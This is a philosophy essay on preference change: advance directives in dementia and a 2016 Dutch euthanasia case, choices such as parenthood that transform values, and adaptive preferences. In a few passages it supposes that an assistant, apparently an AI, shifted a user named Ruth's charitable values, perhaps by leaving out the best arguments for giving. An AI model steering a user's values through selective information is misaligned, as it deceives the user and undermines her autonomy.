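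Valuing something is more than wanting it, but it does not require a grasp of one's whole life. Suppose a retired teacher in a nursing home cannot say what year it is. She wants biscuits at four o'clock, but would not mind if she stopped wanting them. She also refuses a prize for a quiz that another resident won, because taking it would be cheating, and she would be ashamed to stop caring about that. On Jaworska's account, honesty is a value the teacher holds now, and carers should respect it for that reason, whatever her earlier directive says.

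Such a patient's present values may also be old ones. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient who has lost the sense of having a whole life, with a past joined to a future, but who still cares deeply about certain things, even if she forms no new values. Dworkin contrasts a past self who has convictions with a present self who has only pleasures, and that contrast does not fit her.

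Jaworska's argument has unclear implications for Margo, because Firlik's description shows that she enjoys things but not whether she values any of them. If she only enjoys them, the argument gives her present wishes no special authority, and her doctors would have to rely on Dresser's reasons to justify treating her. Even a patient who clearly values things may be unable to work out what follows for a medical decision. The teacher's honesty, for example, does not help decide whether she should have antibiotics. If she cares about seeing her grandchildren, that is a reason to treat her, but someone else may have to make the connection for her.

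### The Dutch euthanasia case of 2016

Since 2002, Dutch law has let doctors perform euthanasia if they meet several conditions and report the death. The patient must have made a voluntary and well-considered request and be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If she can no longer express her will, a directive she wrote while competent can replace an oral request. Margo would not qualify, because she is not suffering. The case that tested the law concerned a 74-year-old woman in a nursing home in The Hague, whose doctor ended her life in April 2016.

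Doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in October 2012, and she wrote a directive around that time. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home, and two of her brothers had also had dementia, so she knew far more about the illness than most people who sign such documents. She wrote that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, and that she wanted euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still somewhat competent. In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I myself think the time is ripe", and added that she trusted doctors to perform euthanasia at her request once her quality of life was poor enough.

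Her later statements were less consistent. The regional euthanasia review committees (RTE), which examine every reported case, describe them in *Decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*. At home she often said she wanted to die, and soon afterwards, "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia to her, she thought it was going too far. When reminded of the nursing home, she said maybe she would want it then. The general practitioner concluded that she no longer understood the question, but could not say exactly when in her last year she had lost the capacity to decide.

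In the nursing home she no longer understood the words "euthanasia" and "dementia". According to the court judgment that Asscher and van de Vathorst translate, she hammered on doors and windows until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But several times, when the subject of dying came up, she said that it was not that bad yet.

Seven weeks before the woman died, her husband asked the nursing home's doctor to act on her directive. The doctor observed her at length, spoke to her family and former doctors, and consulted two independent physicians, who both thought the legal conditions were met. On the day of her death, the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, expecting her to refuse it if asked, and later injected more. When the doctor began to inject the drug that would put her in a coma, the woman sat up. Her family held her while the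 doctor quickly gave her the rest.

### What the boards and courts decided

The case led to six rulings.

| Body | Decision | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The doctor had not met the legal conditions | The directive had two possible readings, so there was no clear request; the doctor sedated the patient secretly and did not stop when she reacted |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous; the doctor gave no weight to the patient's later statements and did not try to discuss the plan with her |
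| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning | The directive was unclear about timing, and the doctor should have tried to talk to her; but the doctor had been thorough, and the patient's movement need not have been resistance |
| District Court of The Hague, September 2019 | No punishable offence | The directive was clear enough in context, and the law did not require the doctor to check for a present wish to die |
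| Supreme Court, criminal case, April 2020 | Upheld the District Court's ruling | Doctors may interpret a directive in the light of all the circumstances, and the District Court had made no error |
| Supreme Court, disciplinary case, April 2020 | Set aside the warning | The board should have formed its own judgement of the doctor's conduct, and was wrong to leave no room for interpretation |

The Dutch Supreme Court heard both cases to clarify the law. Its rulings had no legal consequences for the doctor (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

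Much of the disagreement was about the phrase "at my request". The review committee thought the woman had assumed she would be able to ask for euthanasia when the time came. It said the doctor should have followed this more cautious reading because death is irreversible. The District Court replied that this reading would make the directive pointless, because the directive would only announce a later request. That is a strong legal argument, but a frightened person might well write such a directive to keep control. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, notes that nobody established why she added those words.

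The Supreme Court let doctors use other evidence of a patient's intentions, such as her conversations with her general practitioner and her family. This is sensible, since few people write with legal precision. But Dworkin's argument requires a decision the patient actually made. The more her doctor has to reconstruct that decision, the closer the doctor comes to guessing what she would have wanted.

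The courts and boards also disagreed about how much weight to give the patient's words in the nursing home. The doctor told the regional disciplinary board that she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she did not want euthanasia. The board objected that people with dementia keep the right to refuse it. The District Court saw no point in asking someone who could not understand the question.

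The review committees changed their guidance after the Supreme Court's ruling, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that November. Under the RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, if a patient objects while she can still express her will, her objection can count as withdrawing or changing her directive, and euthanasia cannot then go ahead. A later objection does not withdraw the directive, but the doctor must consider it as evidence of her present condition. The doctor need not ask whether she wants to die now, but must be convinced that she is actually suffering unbearably, not just that she is in the situation she once described as unbearable.

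In practice, a patient who can no longer withdraw her directive may still be able to stop the procedure. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020), Dutch ministers wrote that doctors may not act on a directive if an incompetent patient's behaviour shows that she no longer wants what it requests. They reasoned that she is then not in the situation she described, or is not suffering unbearably. This makes the doctor's remark about going ahead regardless hard to defend as a general policy. It also makes it very important to know when a patient lost capacity, and in this case her general practitioner could not give a date.

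The committees have since revised their code again, updating a limited number of points in the RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), and now plan a new version every six months. Cases like this remain rare. Buijsen counts 947 reports of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which only 14 relied on a written directive. For 2025, Swissinfo's *La eutanasia supera por primera vez el 6% del total de muertes* (2026) gives 499 reports involving dementia and 11 files on patients who had lost capacity, while Skipr's *Aantal meldingen van euthanasie gestegen tot boven de 10.000* (2026) puts the number of such patients at seven.

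### When the later self can judge the earlier reasons

The woman in The Hague had explained that she wrote her directive because of what she had seen happen to her mother. By 2016 she no longer understood what she had asked for, so she could not assess that reason. When she said that it was not that bad yet, she was describing how she felt, not arguing that her earlier decision had been wrong. There was therefore no competent later judgement to weigh against her directive. Treating her words as evidence about her suffering seems right, since she still knew more about that than anyone else.

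Even then, the directive was not enough by itself because, as Asscher and van de Vathorst observe, Dutch law requires the patient's earlier and current interests to agree. They would follow a directive even if the patient did not seem to be suffering, but the law does not allow this. The case supports acting on an earlier decision when the patient can no longer make one and her present condition also favours it. It gives little support to letting Margo die, because her present condition counts against it.

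The dementia case gives even less support to holding Ruth to her January views. In December she can read and understand what she told the assistant in January, and explain why she no longer agrees. For Dworkin, a competent change of mind is a new exercise of autonomy that cancels the earlier decision, even if everyone expects the person to regret it. Dutch guidance likewise lets patients withdraw a directive for as long as they can express their will on the matter.

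Dworkin may blur this distinction when he suggests that a patient has perhaps lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices are "radically discontinuous" with her previous values. Outside dementia, the nobleman's wife could use that test to treat her husband's change of mind as proof of incapacity. The Dutch doctors had separate evidence of incapacity, because their patient no longer understood the word "euthanasia".

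But Ruth's competence does not prove that the assistant treated her honestly. Dworkin thought competent adults should be free to make poor investments as long as nobody deceives them or withholds information. If the assistant left out the best arguments for giving, someone can show them to Ruth and let her decide again, which nobody could do for the woman in The Hague.

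## Choosing to become a parent

Mania and dementia change people against their will. But people also choose to do things they expect to change what they care about, such as emigrating, joining the army or having a child. If preserving one's current preferences were valuable in itself, that would be a reason against doing any of these things.

Suppose Nadia is thirty-four and has no children. She likes her job, her quiet flat and her evenings with friends, and would rather keep that life than become a mother. Three of her friends once felt the same, but since having babies they all say they would rather be at home with the baby than out. Nadia thinks the same would probably happen to her. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled with much the same question for over a decade while deciding whether to adopt. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he asks which values a person should use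 to make a choice that may change those values.

Nadia has ordinary reasons not to have a child, including money, sleep and her friendships. It would be odd for her to add to this list that she would come to love the child more than her evenings out, since that change would make the drawbacks bearable.

Acting on one's present preferences is also different from trying to keep them. Pettigrew imagines a man named Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But Giang would like to care slightly less about seriousness, and he expects that spending more time with his friend Gail would help. If he acts on all his present preferences, including this higher-order one, he will change. Nadia could stay childless because she prefers her present life, yet not mind if she grew fonder of children later.

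### Transformative experience

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that Nadia cannot decide in the natural way, by imagining what being a mother would be like and comparing it with the life she has, because parenthood is a transformative experience. It is epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative, meaning that it changes what a person cares about. An experience can be the first without being the second. Someone who has only ever seen black and white learns what red looks like when she first sees a ripe tomato, but she probably keeps her values.

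Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this to standard decision theory, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose by imagining what each outcome would be like for her, Nadia has to put a value on each experience.
2. She cannot put a value on an experience without knowing what it is like.
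3. She cannot know what having a child of her own is like until she has one.
4. So if she chooses to have a child on this basis, her choice is not rational, and neither is a choice to stay childless on the same basis.

Paul is not claiming that having children is irrational, or that people can't decide rationally on other grounds. For example, Nadia might know, without imagining motherhood, that she cannot afford a child.

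Paul's critics think Nadia can know enough. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, which often gives people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable they would find the new one. Nadia may, for example, have looked after a niece for a fortnight or sat up with a sick friend. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) makes the stronger claim that what an experience feels like depends entirely on facts people can learn beforehand about the experience and themselves. Even if that is true, Nadia might know all those facts and still be unable to work out from them how motherhood would feel. The first reply is more convincing, because she only needs a rough estimate, such as a 70% chance that she would love being a mother and a 10% chance that she would hate it.

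Paul has also objected that someone who relies on surveys and other people's reports is no longer choosing from her own point of view. That is a real drawback, but people accept it when they ask former patients about an operation. A more serious difficulty with Nadia's evidence is that her three friends are reporting what motherhood is like for people whose values have already changed, and Nadia still has to decide whether those values should count.

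### How well people foresee their own changes

Nadia at least expects to change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found in *The End of History Illusion* that most people underestimate how much they will change. Across six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, participants of every age remembered changing considerably but expected to change much less in the future.

The researchers asked some people to fill in a questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others to fill it in as they expected to in ten years' time. They then compared the changes predicted by people at one age with the changes remembered by people ten years older, without following anyone over the decade. If 30-year-olds expect to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds remember changing since 30, at least one group is probably wrong.

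In the first study, 7,519 people rated their personalities, and the predictions showed less change than the memories did. In the second, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. The gap was larger for values, with a regression coefficient of −0.46 compared with −0.14 for personality. It narrowed with age but was still present among people over 50. A third study, of 7,130 people, found a similar pattern for best friends and for favourite music, holidays, food and hobbies.

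Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers relied on people's memories of themselves and lacked data on actual change. The researchers had partly anticipated this objection by comparing their personality results with those of 3,808 American adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The correlation, which would be 1 if nobody had changed, was 0.52 between the two real tests, 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

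This is a reasonable answer, but the two groups were quite different. Quoidbach and colleagues recruited nearly all their own participants through the website of a French television show. About 80% of these participants were women, and they took a different personality test from the Americans. The researchers made no such comparison for values, which matter most for Nadia's choice.

People can also predict too little change without being under any illusion. Suppose each of a woman's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing over ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she may predict no changes, although on average two will change. Similarly, someone who expects to become either more or less outgoing, without knowing which, may sensibly predict her present score. To check whether such uncertainty explained the gap, the researchers asked another 1,163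 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and the gap remained. People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but it is hard to say by how much.

In a final study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Another group said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues took this to show that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. But bands can also get worse in ten years, so changing tastes may not explain the whole difference.

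If Nadia makes the same mistake, she will judge motherhood too much by her present values. With better predictions, she would know what she is going to value, but she would still need a way to choose between those values and the ones she has now.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats Nadia's decision as one she makes for a group. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self is in charge until the next one takes over, and she should take the others' values into account because her decisions affect them.

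For each possible outcome, the rule takes the scores given to it by the selves who exist in that outcome, and averages them:

value of an outcome = (weight of self 1 × her score) + (weight of self 2 × her score) + …

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If Nadia is unsure which outcome an option will lead to, she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. She uses only her present estimates of the probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she uses the best estimates she has now. But her later selves could complain if she ignored what they will value.

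Suppose Nadia and her possible later selves give these scores:

| | Life without children | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia now | 8 | 4 |
| Nadia later, living that life | 8 | 9 |

If Nadia leaves out her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w, life without children is worth 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8. Parenthood is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, which is more than 8 only if w is less than 0.2. If she counts both selves equally, parenthood is worth only 6.5 and she should stay childless.

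This assumes that she is certain to change. Suppose instead that she will come to score parenthood at 9 with probability p, and will otherwise keep scoring it at 4. With w at 0.1, parenthood is worth 8.5 if she changes and 4 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 4 + 4.5p. This exceeds 8 only if p is above about 0.89.

In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She now values conformity only slightly more than directing herself, so she scores conservation at 5 and the police at 3. But she expects police work to make her value conformity more, and she would then score the police at 10. If α is the weight on her present self, she should join the police when 3α + 10(1 − α) > 5, which means α < 5/7, or about 0.71. The result depends heavily on the 10. Pettigrew introduces the case by saying that police work would suit her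 later values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones. A score of 5.5 would fit that description more closely and would reduce the threshold to 0.2.

The same is true for Nadia. If motherhood would make her so devoted that she scored it at 20, the rule would favor parenthood whenever 4w + 20(1 − w) > 8, which means w < 0.75. This could happen even if her present self had most of the weight. Suppose a clinic offered new parents a pill that guaranteed this devotion. The pill would change the rule's recommendation without changing anything Nadia cares about now. Anyone who can shape a person's later self can therefore change what the rule recommends.

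Giving the present self more weight makes it harder to change the decision by manipulating the later self, but does not prevent it. At w = 0.9, parenthood still comes out ahead if the later score is above 44. Manipulating the later self is useless only at w = 1, which gives that self no weight at all. Pettigrew could allow Nadia to give less weight to a self that someone has manipulated, since he leaves the weights largely open. But she would then need a separate account of which changes are legitimate, and her protection against manipulation would come mostly from that account.

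### Which scores to count

Nadia's table does not include how each later self would rate the life she did not lead. In *Prudence for changing selves*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006) gives a reason for leaving these ratings out. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she stays single, so she will wish she had chosen differently whatever she does. Bykvist concludes that how a person would feel about a life if she did not lead it is irrelevant to what is prudent for her.

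Suppose a woman would rate marriage 3 and single life 7 if she married, but would rate single life 5 and marriage 8 if she stayed single. If only her later rating of the life she is living counts, the comparison is 3 against 5, and she should stay single. She will always think that she should have married, but she would have been less satisfied as a wife than she is as a single woman.

Pettigrew's rule matches Bykvist's view of later selves but also counts the present self, who exists in both outcomes. It therefore includes Nadia's present score of 4 for parenthood, although she has never been a mother. Someone who accepts Bykvist's point might well ask why that 4 should count. Dropping it means setting w to 0, and parenthood then wins by 9 to 8. But with no weight on the present self, Nadia should choose any life that would make her fond enough of it, however much she dislikes the idea now.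 Her present opinion may be poorly informed, but it is the formula's only safeguard against someone who wants to change her.

### Comparing scores between selves

This arithmetic assumes that the 8 Nadia gives her present life and the 9 she would later give motherhood are on the same scale. Pettigrew measures how much a person values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. On his scale, the worst outcome Nadia can think of scores 0 and the best scores 10. Her present life scores 8 if she would be equally happy to have it for certain or to take a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

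The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Doubling all the later mother's scores would describe her preferences just as well and change nothing about Nadia, but it would turn the 9 into 18 and raise the threshold for w from 0.2 to about 0.71.

Pettigrew considers several ways to fix a common scale. One is to give every self's worst outcome the same score, and every self's best outcome the same higher score. But then a man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures would value his lemon ice cream more each time he thought of a worse one. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in other people's places. Nadia would have to judge whether losing her job now is worse than being a mother whose child loses a job. Paul denies that people can do this across a transformative experience, and Pettigrew doubts it too. A third suggestion is to find two outcomes that both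 selves value to the same degree. But every fully described outcome includes whether Nadia is a mother, and becoming one will change how much she values nearly all of them.

His own solution relies on comparing differences. The later Nadia might judge that her regard for motherhood has grown by as much as she used to prefer living alone to sharing a flat. Two suitable matches of this kind are enough to put both selves' values on one scale. People can probably do this roughly, at least when they look back. But Nadia has to decide beforehand, so she can only guess what her later self would say. Even when she looks back, the comparison will be unreliable if she has forgotten how much she used to enjoy her quiet flat.

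### What sets the weights

Even with reliable scores, Nadia needs a value for w. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) points out that the part of Pettigrew's theory about rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. So with the scores in the table, Nadia can rationally have a child by setting w at 0.1 or stay childless by setting it at 0.3.

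Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He would give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to the present self's, partly so that people do not abandon their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy. He would also give some weight to past selves if the present self owes her position to their sacrifices. He accepts that this leaves a lot of leeway.

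Burri tests the idea that a person's present self deserves more weight because it is closer. He uses one of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, whose choice resembles Ruth's and the Russian nobleman's. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. On this view, he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. The same view implies that she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better.

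That seems right about Fernanda, but it makes the theory much less useful when people disagree about which values are better. Someone who thinks Ruth's duty is to strangers would give more weight to her January self, and someone who thinks it is to her parents would give more weight to her December self. They could both use Pettigrew's formula and be no closer to agreeing.

Weighting by closeness would give Nadia some protection against manipulation, since a self that someone had changed drastically would count for less. But it would also give less weight to a self that had changed just as much by growing wiser. The protection might also be too weak. If the clinic's pill raised the later score from 9 to 20, parenthood would still have the higher weighted score with w at 0.7.

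### Being glad afterwards

People often make everyday decisions by reasoning that they will later be glad of their choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks this reasoning is usually good but fails for some of the choices that change people most.

Elizabeth Harman gives the ordinary example of an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked. Here the later gladness is good evidence that working was the better choice, because that is why she would be glad.

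Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby, and knows that she would love the child and be glad she had him. Harman argues that she should still wait, because having a child so young would make her life much harder and limit her education. If she does have him, Harman thinks she can later admit that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life in which her son exists, because she loves him. But she doesn't have this reason when she makes her choice, because she doesn't yet have a son to love.

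Harman uses the case to reject a general principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, when her information and judgement will be no worse, she should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, which always aim at the truth, because whom a person loves can affect which preferences are reasonable but not what is true. Harman also discusses parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. That example relies on her view that it would be better for the child to hear, which some deaf people reject, but her argument against the principle does not need the example.

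The girl would be glad whether she had a baby at fourteen or waited and had a different child in her twenties, but Harman argues that having a baby at fourteen would still be unreasonable. Harman also denies that people should choose whatever would make them gladder. In one of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child and would be more intensely glad to have him than she would ever be about having sensibly stopped at four.

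Mary's case is awkward for the weighted average. If her later self would score life with the fifth child at 20 because she could not bear to be without him, the formula treats an attachment created by the choice as a reason for making it. Pettigrew could reply that the score should measure how good she finds her life as a whole, not how strongly she would refuse to undo the choice. That would help, but parents may not be able to separate the two when they report how they feel, and Nadia is relying on those reports.

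Harman's argument shows only that Nadia should look at why she would be glad to have become a mother, not that she should stay childless. She is thirty-four, and motherhood might well go well for her. Harman lists several facts that undermine reasoning from expected gladness: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last also applies outside parenthood. Harman imagines joining the army reserves, becoming tougher and more respectful of authority, and coming to value those traits. Ruth's gladness in December may be similar. If she simply can no longer identify with the woman who gave away a fifth of her salary, her gladness is poor evidence that the change was good.

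### Working towards new values

Pettigrew and Paul describe Nadia as choosing between the values she has and those she would acquire when she had a child. The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire values more gradually and actively than this. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards values they do not yet fully hold.

Someone who is mostly bored by classical music might take a class in it because she suspects it is worth loving. She cannot yet give a music lover's reasons for listening, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake. But she sees her boredom as her own shortcoming and tries to hear what her teacher hears. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value she has only begun to grasp. She knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects better ones later.

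People can approach parenthood this way. A woman who wants to become a mother may spend years looking after her sister's children and talking to her partner about how they would live, and she will go on learning after the birth. On this account, she never has to choose in a single moment for a future self who is a stranger to her. She can also answer Paul, because she can have a good reason to pursue motherhood before she fully knows what it is like. Her later values have some authority even by her earlier standards, since she was trying to acquire them.

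But Nadia only predicts that she would come to value motherhood. She is not trying to, and Callard's account gives her no reason to. The account also cannot cover every legitimate change, since many parents are surprised by how much they come to care about their children. It is better at explaining why some changes are clearly a person's own than at showing that others are not.

Aspiration also makes people easier to exploit. The music student trusts a judgement that she does not yet have, and treats her own resistance as something to overcome. A cult recruit may do the same. The teacher's behaviour therefore matters, including whether the student can ask hard questions, hear from people who disagree, and leave. These freedoms protect the way she forms her values without protecting the values she started with.

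Ruth aspired in January to become steadier in her giving. She did not ask the assistant to help her care less about strangers, so it cannot defend its influence as help with a change she wanted. She may still have changed for good reasons, as parents do when a child changes them in ways they never planned.

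## Contentment with a poor situation: adaptive preferences

Nadia would at least be choosing the life she expects to love, but many people grow content with lives they never chose because they stop wanting what they cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get.

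The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he thought he could not have them. His indifference is therefore a poor reason for giving them to someone else, even though keeping them from him would do him no harm if all that mattered were whether people get what they want.

### Adapting, planning and learning

Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fox also makes a factual mistake, since the grapes are not sour. Elster gives a clearer case in an earlier essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), about a man who misses a promotion he badly wanted. He might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief. He might decide that the top job is not worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or he might realise that he is frustrated and set out to enjoy the free time his lesser job leaves him. Elster calls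 this deliberate change "character planning" and associates it with the Stoics and Buddhists.

Someone who plans his character acts on a higher-order preference, whereas in adaptation something more like a drive relieves his frustration without his noticing. Elster thinks the results often differ too. Adaptation usually makes people think worse of what they cannot have, while character planning makes them think better of what they have. Adaptation also tends to go too far, so people settle for less than they could get. But he accepts that, in general, we can tell the two apart only by looking at how the preference arose.

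Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never adequately explains why one process is worse than the other. The reason can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to sleep. Acting on a higher-order preference doesn't make a change acceptable either. In an example Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, a wife does not want to wash the dishes but has learned to want only obedient desires. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

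Colburn argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because its real explanation has to stay hidden from the person. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. But people can notice some adaptations without losing them. A woman may know that she lost interest in medicine because no college would admit her, and still not want to be a doctor. Nothing is hidden from her, so anyone who finds her preference troubling needs a reason other than Colburn's.

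Adaptation also differs from learning. Elster discusses a farm labourer who would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in a city, but who might prefer the city once he had moved. He might have learned what city life offers, or he might just have got used to it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back. If he would soon prefer the countryside again, he has probably just been getting used to wherever he lives, since moving back would not by itself undo what he had learned. This test is rough, because addictions can also be hard to reverse. Mongin (1991) asks whether a farmer who has worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the land is an addict or an informed man, and his return alone does not show which.

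A labourer who likes wherever he lives creates a problem for anyone who uses later approval to justify a move. His approval would justify moving him to the city and would equally justify moving him back. Elster concludes that if preferences follow circumstances this closely, judging a move by the preferences people have afterwards amounts to ignoring preferences altogether.

### Whether satisfaction is enough

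To show that satisfying adaptive preferences has less worth, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. He gives no figures, but these scores fit his assumptions:

| | Score by people's wants before | Score by people's wants after |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial society | 7 | 2 |
| Industrial society as it was | 4 | 5 |
| A fairer industrial society | 5 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people begin in the society they like best, with a satisfaction score of 7. After society changes, they would hate to go back, but they score only 5 because they now want a fairer society that they do not have. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to say the change was bad. Elster thinks this conclusion is unacceptable. People used to want only what they had, and he counts their wanting more as a gain in autonomy that can outweigh some loss of satisfaction. If only satisfaction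 mattered, he says, tranquillisers would be a good way to solve social problems.

Elster is right that contentment is not all that matters, but his example has weaknesses. Mongin objects that it requires pre-industrial people to have opinions about a society they could hardly have imagined. The example also violates Elster's own tentative condition for autonomous preferences, that a change in the available options should not completely reverse how someone ranks two things. Here people prefer the old society before the change and the new one after it. Elster also admits that he has no definition of autonomy, so it is hard to know how much loss of satisfaction a gain in autonomy would justify.

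He also sees that people might be frustrated because they expect too much, rather than because they have better aims. He cites a well-known study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. Perhaps those soldiers had begun to want a promotion they would otherwise have dismissed, or perhaps their hopes exceeded their chances. Either way, a commander who judged promotion systems by complaints alone would have preferred the one that promoted fewer people.

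### Women who came to accept deprivation

The Indian economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers in an area near Calcutta reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Anyone who allocated medical care based on these answers would have given priority to the widowers.

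Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes severely malnourished women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now."

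The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but the women in Andhra Pradesh may never have wanted clean water enough to miss it, since they had never known anything else. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing only one kind of adaptation. The women also learned that they were malnourished, so part of what changed was their knowledge of the facts.

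Nussbaum's other examples are more mixed. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She had resigned herself to the marriage but was hardly satisfied with it. She later left him, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children. She did not complain, and according to Nussbaum she did not think that anyone was wronging her.

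Nussbaum rejects the view that policy should give equal weight to whatever people happen to want, because such a policy would leave Jayamma's wages as they are. She also rejects the view that what people want is irrelevant once experts know what is good for them. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and would not choose to go back.

The women's approval of the programme is weaker evidence because the officials who improved their lives also taught them how to judge the improvement. Critics of such programmes would call this brainwashing, but the women have now lived both ways, which they had not when they were content, and anyone can check whether the water is clean and the women are eating enough. Their growing discontent with the local government does not show that the programme harmed them.

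### When adapting is reasonable

Distrusting every preference that people have fitted to their circumstances would be a mistake. Suppose a young woman wants to be a dancer until she injures her knee, and then comes to love teaching dance. It would be odd to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count because she would once have preferred to perform. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, namely those the person endorses on reflection. If the teacher still endorses her preference after thinking about it, she has as good a reason to act on it as on any other.

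This seems right about the teacher. It works less well for Friedman's obedient wife, who would endorse her wish to be obedient because the upbringing that gave her the wish also taught her what to approve of. Bruckner accepts that some kinds of reflection are too weak to count, while requiring full information would be too strict. It is difficult to find a standard between the two that adaptation has not already affected.

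Contentment that comes from adaptation is hard to dismiss in the case of people who become disabled. In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues compared the views of emergency medical staff in the United States with those of people who had survived severe spinal cord injuries. Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive after such an injury, but 92% of the survivors were glad. And 17% of the staff expected that their quality of life after an injury would be average or better, while 86% of the survivors rated their own that way.

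The survivors who answered were not necessarily typical, since the study could not include people who had died. They could also be glad to be alive and still badly want a cure. Even so, the gap is very large, and unlike the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme, the survivors knew from experience what the alternative was like. Telling them that they are content only because they have adapted would be insulting and often wrong.

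The philosopher Serene Khader warns that calling preferences adaptive can make it too easy to overrule people. Outsiders may take a woman's acceptance of an unfair arrangement as proof that she can't think for herself, when she is making the best of bad options. Suppose a woman hands her wages to her husband because he would otherwise throw her out and keep the children. She may dislike the arrangement as much as any outsider does, and an official who stops the payments for her own good could take away her only protection. Khader still thinks outsiders can question preferences that damage a person's basic well-being and that she would probably give up in better conditions. But they should find out whether this is the case by talking to her, and should not treat her as if she had no will of her own.

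Offering people more options is usually safer than overruling them. Nussbaum wants governments to ensure that women can have things like good health and education, but to let them choose what to do with these opportunities. Elster considers letting people try other ways of life before they commit to one. But he warns that children who spent every second year in the countryside might have less character of their own, even though they might choose better between town and country.

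### Approval that would have come anyway

Elster remarks that a man's belief in his coming promotion may be true and well founded but still be wishful thinking, if he would have believed it even without good reason. Similarly, a person's later endorsement of a change in herself counts for less if the process that changed her would have led her to endorse the change whether or not it was good.

Probability makes this more exact:

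odds that the change was good, given that she endorses it = odds beforehand × (chance she would endorse a good change ÷ chance she would endorse a bad one).

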